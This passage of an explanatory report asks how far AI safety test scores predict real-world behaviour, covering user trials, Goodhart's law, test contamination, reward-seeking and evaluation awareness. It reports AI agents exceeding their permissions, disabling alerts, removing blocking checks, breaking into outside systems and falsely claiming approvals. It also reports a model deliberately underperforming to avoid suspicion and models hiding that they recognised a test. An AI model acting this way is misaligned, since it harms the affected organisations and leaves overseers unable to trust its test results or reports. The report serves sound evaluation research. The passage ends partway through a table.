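Few other studies compare test results with later behaviour. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six OpenAI models behaved on a test of whether agents respect warnings with how they behaved in similar situations in real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the real situations came from anonymised records of Codex. All six models did worse on the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

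Because the gaps between test results and behaviour in use varied so much from model to model, two models with the same test score could differ by up to 27 points in use. If the test had made every model look 20 points worse, it would still be good for comparing them. OpenAI says that models with better test scores still tended to do better in use, so the scores kept some value for ranking. Hsu and Arnesen think the models' guesses about what the test measured may explain the gap. According to Infobae, they also caution that they could only roughly match test cases with real ones and that six models are a small sample.

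Safety tests can miss problems that appear when a model is used. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model that can work on a task for a long time. Staff saw new kinds of failure that existing tests had missed, and the company paused access. It then wrote new tests, improved the model's training and added monitoring of whole sessions before restoring limited access. This single case can't show how often tests fail in this way, especially since developers have little reason to write about the times their tests missed nothing.

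Other studies measure either behaviour in use or test performance, but not both. Zhang reports how often agents in real coding sessions merged code without permission and falsely claimed that reviewing agents had approved it, but gives no matching test scores. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) drew on 37 public incidents to design an artificial test of workplace agents. The incidents helped make the tasks realistic, but they don't show how often such events happen or whether models with low scores cause more of them.

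Benchmark researchers know about this gap. Wang and colleagues also tested the validity of agent benchmarks on held-out data, but rated those results their weakest because the tests had little statistical power. Industry developers told Li and colleagues that safety evaluations are necessary for consequential decisions, so companies are making those decisions with little published evidence about how well the scores predict behaviour in use. None of these studies compares scores with recorded injuries or financial losses.

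### Why OpenAI combines three kinds of evidence

In its December account of how it measures alignment, OpenAI describes three methods and the weaknesses of each. The first is a fixed test for each known problem, such as agents getting round an explicit denial. The company runs the same tests on successive models, which makes regressions easy to see. But a setting that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

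OpenAI also observes models during training and in use. In training, it tracks how often monitors flag misaligned behaviour, and it can change or pause a run if the rate rises. In use by its own staff, it found that an agent had turned off security alerts because a user had told it not to send Slack messages. The agent had interpreted the instruction as covering monitoring notifications, a misunderstanding that a test writer might never have anticipated.

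Observing models in use also leaves gaps. Monitors miss some misbehaviour, and rare failures may take a long time to appear. Safeguards that block an action also prevent researchers from seeing what the agent would have done next. OpenAI's staff mostly do research and programming, so their experience is a poor guide to how 13-year-olds will use a homework assistant. Comparing two models is also difficult because they normally have different users and tasks. Deployment simulation makes the comparison fairer by replaying the same conversations with both.

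OpenAI searches for failures that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for by giving AI agents a large amount of computing power and having them look for ways to make a model misbehave. The agents can change the task, see what happens and try again. They have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, trying to escape a restricted environment to recover lost data, and inventing replacement records without telling the user.

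An audit like this can show that a failure is possible but not how common it is, because the auditor keeps changing the situation until something goes wrong. Suppose an auditor gets the homework assistant to invent a pupil's missing marks after 5,000 attempts. The developer could then replay real conversations about marks to estimate how often this would happen in schools, and write a fixed test to check whether the next version still does it. OpenAI already turns confirmed audit findings into fixed tests, which it uses to compare models and try out remedies.

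## The users and products that model tests leave out

Even a forecast based on real conversations predicts only the model's replies, and a reply helps or harms people only through what someone does with it. If the homework assistant gives a pupil the wrong dose of a painkiller, nobody gets hurt as long as the pupil checks with a parent before taking any. A pupil who misreads a correct dose can still be harmed.

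Before a model reaches a pupil, a supplier turns it into a product by adding standing instructions, filters, a screen to type into and perhaps web search. The pupil then asks a question in their own words, reads the reply and decides what to do. Most benchmarks leave out nearly all of this. They send the model a question that an expert wrote and grade its reply.

The last two steps fit in a short formula. If a is the share of replies that are right, u the chance that a user acts well after a right reply, and v the chance after a wrong one, then

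P(user acts well) = a × u + (1 − a) × v.

A benchmark estimates a, and only for questions worded as its writers worded them. To learn u and v, researchers have to study people.

### Medical advice from chatbots

Researchers at Oxford did this in a randomised trial that *Nature Medicine* published in February 2026 as *Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public*. Its lead author, Andrew Bean, also led the review of 445 benchmarks. An earlier version was titled *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions*.

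The trial had 1,298 participants in Britain, most without medical training. They read everyday scenarios written by doctors, such as one in which a young man develops a severe headache after a night out. They had to say what condition might explain the symptoms and what to do, from treating it at home to calling an ambulance. A panel of doctors had agreed on the right course of action beforehand. Three groups each used one model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. Heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?* reports the results.

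| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the scenario directly | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | at most 34.5% | about 43% |
| People using their usual sources | 47% | about 43% |

People with a chatbot were worse at naming the condition than people without one. The two groups were about equally good at deciding what to do, which matters more to a patient. Yet the models alone had done better than the people without a chatbot on both measures.

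When the models replied to users' own descriptions, they named at least one relevant condition in 65% to 73% of conversations, a drop of 20 to 30 percentage points. Users then left many of the correct suggestions out of their final answers. They used them at most about half the time, even assuming that every correct answer came from a conversation in which the model had named the condition.

The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) gives examples of the first problem. One participant mentioned severe stomach pains lasting an hour but left out where they were and how often they came. The model suggested indigestion, but the correct answer was gallstones. Two other participants had the same scenario, a bad headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One called the headache terrible, and GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and rest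 in a dark room. The other wrote that it had come on suddenly and was the worst ever, and GPT-4o told them to go to the emergency room. Sudden onset is an important warning sign, so GPT-4o had a reason to answer differently, but a doctor would have asked the participant who called the headache terrible how it began.

Testing a model on its own can also miss whether users recognize its good advice. According to the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026), the models often mixed good and bad recommendations, and users struggled to tell them apart. A grader who checks only whether a reply contains the right diagnosis will pass a reply that lists it fourth, after three harmless conditions.

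Ute Schmid, a computer scientist at the University of Bamberg, told heise online that it is somewhat misleading to call the 94.9% the models' performance "alone", because people with expertise probably wrote those queries. Her objection to the label is fair, and it also explains what the benchmark was missing, since someone with a stomach ache has no doctor's summary to paste in. The participants did have one and still passed on only part of it. However, they were describing somebody else's invented illness, and people who are really in pain may know more about their illness and may try harder.

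### Exam questions and simulated patients

Neither of the usual tests would have predicted these results. The researchers compared the models' scores on MedQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions, with users' results. Heise online reports that the MedQA score was higher in 26 of 30 comparisons, and that scores above 80% sometimes corresponded to user results below 20%.

The researchers also had language models play the patients. The Decoder's *AI's medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck* reports that these simulated users did better than real ones and behaved differently. A simulated patient has many of the same tendencies as the model it is talking to, and it probably doesn't forget the second paragraph of the scenario or skim the reply.

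The same thing happens outside medicine. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks from τ-bench, a test of agents that serve customers. The simulators were too cooperative and too uniform in style, and they seldom showed realistic frustration or ambiguity. Agents succeeded more often with the simulators than with people, and the simulators gave more positive feedback. This is a problem for the long simulated conversations that Anthropic recommends for wellbeing tests. A developer needs to check its simulated teenagers against real ones before trusting the failure rate from the test.

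### Newer models and trained users

All three models in the Oxford trial are now old. An OpenAI spokesperson told the New York Times (in a report carried by The Star) that the current models are much better at health questions and about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question. If that is right, the change addresses one of the main causes of failure. But the figures come from OpenAI and cover only the models' behaviour, not what users did afterwards.

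A co-author of the trial, writing in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, replies that studies of newer versions suggest the same problems remain. One such study tested ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. The study's researchers wrote 60 cases and varied each in 16 ways, for 960 responses. The University of Nebraska Medical Center's *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports that the product recommended less urgent care than needed in 52% of emergencies. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* tested 16 ChatGPT models on 45 cases, ten times each, and found no overall improvement in the newer ones. The most accurate model, o1-mini, was right 78% of the time.

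These studies used written cases and no members of the public, so they don't repeat the Oxford trial. They share the limitation that the Oxford researchers criticized, which can make a model look worse as well as better. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) used the ChatGPT Health cases to argue that part of the measured failure came from how the test posed the questions. Newer models may well help the public more than GPT-4o did, but showing this would require a trial with members of the public.

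Results also depend on who the users are. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, those who used a model gave the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those who didn't. Medical students know which symptoms to report and can judge whether a suggestion fits. But medical training doesn't always ensure that a model helps. *Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students*, a pilot trial in simulated emergencies, found that teams with a model were no faster or more accurate than teams without one. In 3 of the 18 scenarios, every team with a model chose a wrong answer, and these teams often deferred to it.

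Doctors can also rely too much on a model. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports a study in which 46 physicians made 736 paired decisions about skin conditions with a model's help. The researchers didn't warn them that some of its answers and citations were wrong. The model made the physicians more accurate overall but also led some of them to repeat its mistakes.

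This kind of reliance can cancel out an improvement in the model. Suppose users always act well after a correct reply. With a model that is correct 80% of the time, they stay wary and catch 60% of its errors, so they act well 92% of the time (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6). With a model that is correct 90% of the time, they relax and catch only 10% of its errors, so they act well 91% of the time, slightly less often than before, even though the benchmark score rose by ten points. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use the term "calibration debt" for the growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much reliance is justified. They suspect that this gap often becomes visible only when something serious goes wrong.

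There is less evidence about whether people act on an answer after reading it. Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, surveyed 297 people, of whom 63 had used chatbots for health information. Thirty of the 63 followed the advice, and 12 checked it against another source. Both rates were lower than for search engines. People may therefore have been more cautious about acting on a chatbot's advice, but not about checking it. The sample is small and comes from a website for paid survey-takers, and the survey predates the products people use now.

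### The same model through two doors

The same model can answer the same question differently depending on the product. Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* with GPT-5.3 Instant, then the default model for people using ChatGPT without logging in. They used the model through the ChatGPT website and through the API, which most benchmark researchers use, each with web search on and off.

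The researchers drew 198 questions from BBQ, a bias benchmark, and 203 from SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test covering seven kinds of safety. They asked each question three times in each condition within one week, collecting 4,812 responses. In the table, a question counts as inconsistent if its three answers weren't all the same.

| Test and setting | Accuracy, API | Accuracy, website | Inconsistent, API | Inconsistent, website |
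|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ, no search | 81.9% | 79.1% | 13.1% | 14.7% |
| BBQ, search | 77.8% | 75.9% | 19.2% | 21.2% |
| SafetyBench, no search | 88.5% | 85.9% | 6.4% | 12.3% |
| SafetyBench, search | 80.6% | 84.4% | 12.8% | 8.4% |

Without search, the website was slightly less accurate than the API on both benchmarks, though the difference on BBQ could be due to chance. Search had a larger effect, lowering accuracy on both benchmarks through both the website and the API. The drop was almost 8 percentage points for SafetyBench through the API, which put the website ahead. A regulator who required 85% on SafetyBench would pass this model with search off and fail it with search on, whether it was tested through the website or the API.

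Without search, the website answered 85.9% of SafetyBench questions correctly, compared with 88.5% for the API. Encarnación and colleagues write that the website was roughly half as likely to answer a question correctly, but this overstates the difference because their figure of 0.53 is an odds ratio from a statistical model.

Switching between the API and the website adds some disagreement between answers, but less than ordinary randomness does. On BBQ without search, answers differed 8.9% of the time between two API runs, 10% between two website runs, and 13% between an API run and a website run.

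The sources differed far more than the answers. With search on, an average of only 4% of the web pages cited for a question appeared by both routes. Some of the difference would occur even between two searches by the same route. The mismatch still matters to the school district, because a pupil who clicks on a link reads a page that nobody checked when testing the model through the API.

The researchers also found that the model sometimes refused to answer a question on one run and answered it on another. They conclude that a guardrail is useless if a user can get past it by asking again. That is true, but there were only six such refusals, all on BBQ questions, which don't ask for anything dangerous. They are poor evidence of how the model guards against dangerous requests.

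The audit covers one model family, two benchmarks that may have been in the model's training data, and only multiple-choice questions. Its accuracy figures suggest that API tests are a tolerable guide to this particular website with search turned off. A homework assistant with its supplier's instructions, filters and textbook collection could differ much more from the bare model. The district should ask the supplier for test results from the finished product, in the settings pupils will use.

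### When a test overstates the danger

People can fail to get harmful help from a model for the same reasons they fail to get good medical advice. Leading models outperform experts on some written biology tests, which has raised fears that they could help untrained people do dangerous laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether models with such scores help novices in a real laboratory.

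The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use language models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions and work on five tasks that modelled skills with both peaceful and harmful uses. Nobody gave them technical guidance. The group with language models could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each person was in.

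Four people with access to a model completed the three core tasks (5.2%), as did five without (6.6%), so access didn't measurably help on the study's main outcome. The planners had expected about 40% with a model and 19% without, and a survey of specialists and skilled forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. The forecasters overestimated how well novices would do in general and, it seems, how much a model would help them.

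But so few people finished that the trial can't rule out a large effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If models had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. A modest benefit is more likely than none. Participants with models did better on four of the five tasks, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. An analysis done afterwards, which pooled all the tasks, estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

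Hong and colleagues suggest two reasons for the gap. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language, while novices may not know what to ask or recognise a wrong answer. Novices may also not make full use of a model, since 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for it to analyse. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone. People using models became less confident in them between the second and eighth weeks, while people without access became more confident that a model would have helped.

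A developer that relied only on the written tests would probably have overestimated how much these models helped the average novice. But the developer needs to consider more than the average, because one determined person who succeeds could do far more harm than a hundred who give up. Someone with some training might also get much more help from a model, as the rheumatology students did. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, and they tested models from 2025. For a newer model, a high score on a written test is still a good reason to run a laboratory trial.

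### Is safety a property of a model?

In their 2024 AI Snake Oil essay *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that tests of a model alone can't settle most safety questions, however good the tests are. In their view, such a question has no definite meaning until someone specifies where and how people will use the model.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing. A phishing email may read like an ordinary deadline reminder but link to a harmful page, which the model never sees. The only way to guarantee that a model never writes a phishing email is to have it refuse to write emails. Similarly, a model can't tell whether someone asking an essay question is doing homework or pursuing a hobby. They conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, for instance in email scanners, and that red-teamers should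 look for early warnings of what attackers could do.

They also argue that people believe safety is a property of the model because it would be convenient if it were. A company could then establish that its model was safe enough to release, and everyone would know whom to blame if the model proved unsafe.

Their argument is convincing about phishing, but missing context doesn't always make refusal pointless. Suppose a share m of the people making some request mean harm, that answering one of them does harm h, and that answering anyone else does good b. Refusing everyone is then better than answering everyone if

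m × h > (1 − m) × b.

If one in 10,000 requests for a work email comes from a fraudster, refusing them all makes sense only if a fraud is about 10,000 times as bad as a refused email. The fraud would have to be even worse than that if fraudsters could easily write the emails themselves. For detailed help with a weapon that could kill thousands, the harm is so large that refusing is better even if nearly everyone who asks is just curious. Narayanan and Kapoor accept a similar trade-off in a note on sexual images. A model can't know whether the person shown has consented, and they think refusing to generate any nudity is worthwhile for many developers.

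They also make an exception for material that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as sexual images of children. They say their argument is weaker for bias, accidents and reward hacking than for misuse. They don't apply it to people's overreliance on bad medical advice, where they think it makes sense to study models. The Oxford trial suggests that they conceded too much on medical advice. When tested alone, the models gave the right answer far more often than people using them did, so a study of the models alone would have missed most of the problem.

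Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the product or its surroundings, and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful. His claim is about where to intervene, and Narayanan and Kapoor could accept much of it, since they don't think training models to refuse is useless.

A stronger reply is that a model keeps some properties wherever people use it. Flammability is a property of a fabric, even though a fire also needs air and a flame, so a furniture maker has good reason to test for it without knowing where the sofa will end up. A model's tendency to cheat when it can't solve a task honestly is similar. It may do no harm in a product that never gives the model a hard task, but every company that builds a coding agent on the model will have to deal with it. Capabilities also carry over from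 one product to another, although the laboratory trial shows that users may not be able to use them.

McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) distinguish between downstream and upstream safety in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*. Downstream safety work assesses a system in its context of use, such as a self-driving car on particular roads at particular speeds. Upstream safety concerns matters beyond any one application, such as whether a model can evade human control or will explain how to make bombs. Benchmarks of a model alone are best suited to upstream questions. Kasneci and Kasneci, by contrast, describe safety as a property that emerges from the whole "deployment stack", including the people and institutions around the model. They are right about the final outcome, but testing the parts is still useful, as it is for a car's brakes.

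The two kinds of work also fall to different people. The school district can decide how pupils use the assistant, but it has to rely on the developer to retrain the model, and the developer doesn't know what happens in the classroom. If the developer publishes the model's weights, other people can run it without the original product's filters or monitoring. Tests of the model alone then matter more, because the developer no longer controls any safeguard outside the model. Even the model's safety training may not survive if someone trains it further.

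## When developers or models respond to the test

Suppose the school district publishes its 1,000 test requests along with the 95% pass mark, and three suppliers compete for the contract. Each supplier has a reason to raise its score at the lowest cost, which may not mean making its assistant safer for 13-year-olds. It could train the assistant on the published requests, or build dozens of versions and submit whichever scores best. The assistant may also respond differently to the test than to a pupil if something in the requests shows that they are part of a test. In all these cases, the score can rise without the assistant becoming any safer for pupils.

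### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once a government uses it for control. Most people know Goodhart's law in a later wording, that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, describes four ways this can happen: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

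The regressional variant is the simplest, and it needs no cheating. Suppose each version of an assistant has a true level of safety T, and its score S also includes some noise ε:

S = T + ε.

If T and ε are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, and the noise averages zero, then

expected T, given S = μ + ½(S − μ),

where μ is the average score. On average, half of a top scorer's advantage is real and the other half is luck. If the average score is 80 and the best version scores 90, its true level is probably around 85. A less noisy test does better. With a noise variance a quarter as large as the variance in true safety, 80% of the advantage would be real.

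Choosing from more versions makes the overstatement worse. If T and ε each have a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of 10 versions will score about 91 on average and have a true level of about 85. The best of 100 will score about 98 and have a true level of about 89. The supplier gets a safer assistant by testing more versions, but its score is about 9 points too high instead of 5.

The district can correct for this by testing the winner again on new questions, where its luck will probably not repeat. Retesting corrects only for luck with particular questions or runs. If a version scored well because the grader gives higher scores to long refusals, the same grader will give it that advantage again.

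In the extremal variant, a measure that tracks safety over its usual range stops doing so at the extremes. Among assistants that refuse between 60% and 90% of dangerous requests, the ones that refuse more may well be safer. But an assistant that a supplier has pushed to refuse 99.9% could be refusing so many harmless questions that pupils use other tools instead. In the causal variant, changing a measure doesn't change the outcome it predicts. For example, premature heartbeats predicted death, so doctors suppressed them, but this didn't prevent deaths.

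The adversarial variant involves someone who knows the measure and has different aims from the people using it. In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and ran the pollution controls fully only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The laboratory test had measured the exhaust correctly, but researchers found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road.

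### Leaked questions and familiar tests

A supplier can also gain an unearned score by accident, because developers train models on text from all over the internet and a published benchmark may be in it. Suppose a share c of the questions has leaked, and the model now passes all of those. If its true failure rate is f, its measured rate will be

(1 − c) × f.

If a tenth of the questions leak to a model that fails 5% of the time, and it passes all the leaked ones, its measured failure rate drops to 4.5%, which hardly matters. If half leak, the measured rate drops to 2.5%, and the model looks better than an uncontaminated one that fails 4% of the time.

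Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes the company's precautions for its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Many of the scenarios were new in each run, so those scenarios had no fixed list that could leak. For public datasets, Anthropic relied on canary strings, unusual markers that let a developer find and remove any document containing them. Canary strings don't help if someone copies a question to a forum without the marker. Anthropic knew of no case in which it had trained the model on the test data.

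Training on situations that resemble the test is harder to judge. It may teach a model to behave well in general or only in situations of that type, and Anthropic accepts that it can make a test somewhat less predictive of behaviour in new situations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, describes a useful way to check whether good behaviour extends beyond the training data. OpenAI used AI attackers to write jailbreaks, and half the prompts in each fixed jailbreak test came from an attacker that had written none of the training data. If a model resisted the familiar attacker much better than the unfamiliar one, its result against the unfamiliar attacker would be the better guide to how it would handle attacks by strangers.

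In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi raises a concern about the August edition of Anthropic's report: a company that knows what it will measure will tend to manage the result. Suppose researchers try ten training recipes and keep the one whose model does best in the alignment assessment. Even if they never trained on the questions, they have selected for a high score, including whatever part of it was luck.

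Tests that developers write after an accident are especially open to this worry, because a company determined not to repeat the accident might prevent that and little else. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI-sharing platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. The company then built an evaluation to test whether a model given a very hard or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. In a later revision to the system card, OpenAI warned that seeing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

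The same card also reports a broader test, a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks. In it, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This suggests that the improvement extends beyond one scenario. The reduction is much smaller than a fall from 48% to zero, although the two results measure different things.

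### Models that aim at the grader

In reinforcement learning, a grader determines which of a model's outputs earn a reward. The model may learn to do what the developer wanted, or it may learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second behavior reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, nobody can tell the two apart by watching what the model does.

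Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether a model's conduct depends on what it believes about its grader. They made two copies of the same model and trained each on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. If a model's conduct doesn't depend on the grader, the two copies should behave similarly.

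The researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it had learned that the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. The individual rates are harder to interpret because both sets of documents mentioned honesty so often that they made the earlier version break its promise much less than before. In a broader comparison across 14 coding evaluations, the models also became more likely to side with the grader as training went on, while their choices between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little. Training therefore seems to have made the models more sensitive to the grader in particular, though the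 trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others.

These versions of o3 came from a training run aimed at capabilities, without safety training, so the percentages don't apply to the public version, let alone to a model from late 2026. But the same method gave a sensible result when Højmark and colleagues tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to hack its rewards. Its average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

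A reward-seeking model that correctly guesses what a safety benchmark's grader rewards will do well, and its score will mostly measure how well it guesses. Retraining it on the cases it failed may only improve its guesses. Højmark and colleagues add that its behaviour becomes unpredictable where there is no grader, or where it infers there is none. A buyer most needs the score to predict behaviour in those situations.

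A model can also score lower on purpose because it suspects someone may check its work. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos, in which a model obtained the correct answers without permission and then submitted a deliberately worse solution. Its stated reason was that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

### Models that recognise a test

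Even a model with no general habit of pleasing graders can change its behavior when it recognizes that it is being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. In *Evaluation Awareness*, O'Brien describes two ways a model can use it to seem less dangerous. The model can underperform on tests of dangerous capabilities, which is called sandbagging, or it can appear safer and more cooperative than it is.

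The effect on a measured failure rate depends on three numbers:

measured rate = a × r₁ + (1 − a) × r₀.

Here a is the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test, r₁ is how often it misbehaves in those runs, and r₀ is how often it misbehaves in the others. Suppose that a is 60%, and that in real use the model never suspects a test and misbehaves 5% of the time. If recognising a test cuts its misbehaviour to 1%, the measured rate will be 2.6%, about half the real one. If recognition raises misbehaviour to 20%, the measured rate will be 14%, nearly three times the real one.

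The second possibility fits the OpenAI models that respected warnings less often in a test than in real use. OpenAI found this somewhat surprising, because these models did a lot of metagaming, and one might expect a model that thinks about oversight to behave better in tests. The gap might come from the models' guesses about the purpose of the test. A model might treat a warning as part of the puzzle if it thinks the test measures skill, but stop if it thinks the test measures obedience. A buyer could still have used the scores to rank these models, but would have been badly misled about how often they respect warnings in real use.

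Test awareness is difficult to measure because models don't always mention their suspicions. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic's researchers examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview. In about 29% of transcripts from behavioural testing, they found signs that the model suspected a test but wrote nothing about it, so a search of its written reasoning would have missed these cases.

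The problem may be getting harder, since OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. In its system card, OpenAI specifies that its metagaming rates cover only written reasoning. It also distinguishes metagaming from "oversight gaming," in which a model acts on such reasoning in a way that undermines the result's meaning. A model that remarks on a test but then does the task as usual has metagamed without affecting what the result means.

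A model may be able to recognise a test but rarely do so. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models, working as research assistants in a simulated AI company, would sabotage safety research. They also analysed whether the models could distinguish tests from deployment and how inclined they were to do so. A model that can make this distinction but rarely does would give fairly trustworthy results today, but a later version might make it more often.

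Comparing runs in which a model mentions being tested with runs in which it doesn't is not enough to show how much recognition changes its behaviour. The model will mention tests more often in strange scenarios, which may cause misbehaviour for other reasons. To try to isolate the effect of recognition, Anthropic's researchers found patterns in Claude Opus 4.6's internal activity that seemed to represent being tested, suppressed them, and ran most of the tests on which their conclusions depended both with and without this change. They concluded that awareness had a moderate effect, mainly on how willing the model was to cooperate with harmful instructions. This is better evidence than a count of remarks, though it relies on the researchers having found the right patterns.

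Anthropic said its biggest challenge in assessing alignment was that a model might reliably recognise tests and act differently in them, but it considered this risk adequately managed for Opus 4.6. However, Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that by August the company thought models might recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believed, and that its ways of measuring this were imperfect.

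The obvious remedy is to make tests more realistic. Replaying real conversations does this well for chat, where GPT-5.2 seldom recognised the replays as tests. For invented scenarios, Anthropic found that added realism left the rate of misaligned behaviour broadly similar for most models. Several models did take fewer harmful actions on their own initiative, but researchers who read the transcripts concluded that this was probably because some models missed the temptation among the ordinary material added for realism. A test of whether an agent would misuse a password therefore has to ensure that the agent finds it.

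### Real systems mistaken for simulations

A model can also make the opposite error and treat real use as a test. In September 2026, Anthropic published a review of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. All four happened in cybersecurity exercises built by the same outside partner. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet.

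In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. Anthropic withdrew that explanation in the September review. It found that the models had tended to dismiss or misread evidence that their surroundings were real, which it calls biased reasoning. They had also been willing to risk harm to finish a task, which it calls recklessness.

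Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was dealing with a real company but assumed that the exercise permitted this. When researchers reran parts of the transcript with added clues that it was not authorised, it went ahead much less often. An internal research model tested whether the internet was real and wrongly decided that it was a complete replica. The model stopped when it discovered the mistake, but in most of the researchers' reruns it carried on.

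Claude Mythos 5, the model that worried Anthropic most, released harmful software that real systems installed, and it wrote throughout that nothing was real. When researchers showed other copies of the model individual pieces of evidence from the incident, without the rest of the transcript, those copies were much more likely to interpret the evidence as signs of a real system. The researchers also replayed the incident with stronger hints that it wasn't a simulation. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

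A model's statement that it is in a test may be an excuse for what it does rather than the reason. If the model would have done the same thing anyway, a tester who corrects the score by removing runs with such statements throws away good evidence of danger.

Anthropic's audits before release did not reveal misalignment this severe. The company had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise with mixed signals about whether it was real and no solution within its permitted scope. It has since built one that simulates the incident. In it, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. But the newer models acted harmfully only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which this time was true. The result therefore can't show whether they would refrain from attacking a real system,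 and no responsible tester could run that test.

Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as bad as these four incidents. It thinks such behaviour is unlikely when nobody has told a model to carry out an attack. It also found no sign that the models had tried to hide their actions or had goals beyond the exercise. But this can also happen without a misconfiguration. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, in which testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and it took unauthorised actions there.

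### How much a clean assessment should reassure

An assessment that finds nothing wrong is reassuring only to the extent that it would have caught a bad model. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's account of sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement with the company was over the alignment assessment, whose ability to detect misalignment it doubted. METR thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the results, and it knew of some minor misaligned behaviour that the assessment had missed, so the assessment could have missed more.

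Bayes' rule shows how much sensitivity matters. Imagine 1,000 models, of which 50 have dangerous goals and 950 are sound, and an assessment that every sound model passes. If the assessment catches 90% of the dangerous models, 5 of them will pass along with the 950 sound ones, so a model that passes has a 5 in 955 chance of being dangerous, or about 0.5%. If the assessment catches only 30%, then 35 dangerous models will pass, and the chance is 35 in 985, or about 3.6%. Before the assessment it was 5%. In general,

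P(dangerous, given a pass) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)],

where p is the probability before the assessment, known as the prior, and d is the probability of detection.

| Prior | After a pass, if detection is 90% likely | After a pass, if detection is 30% likely |
|---|---|---|
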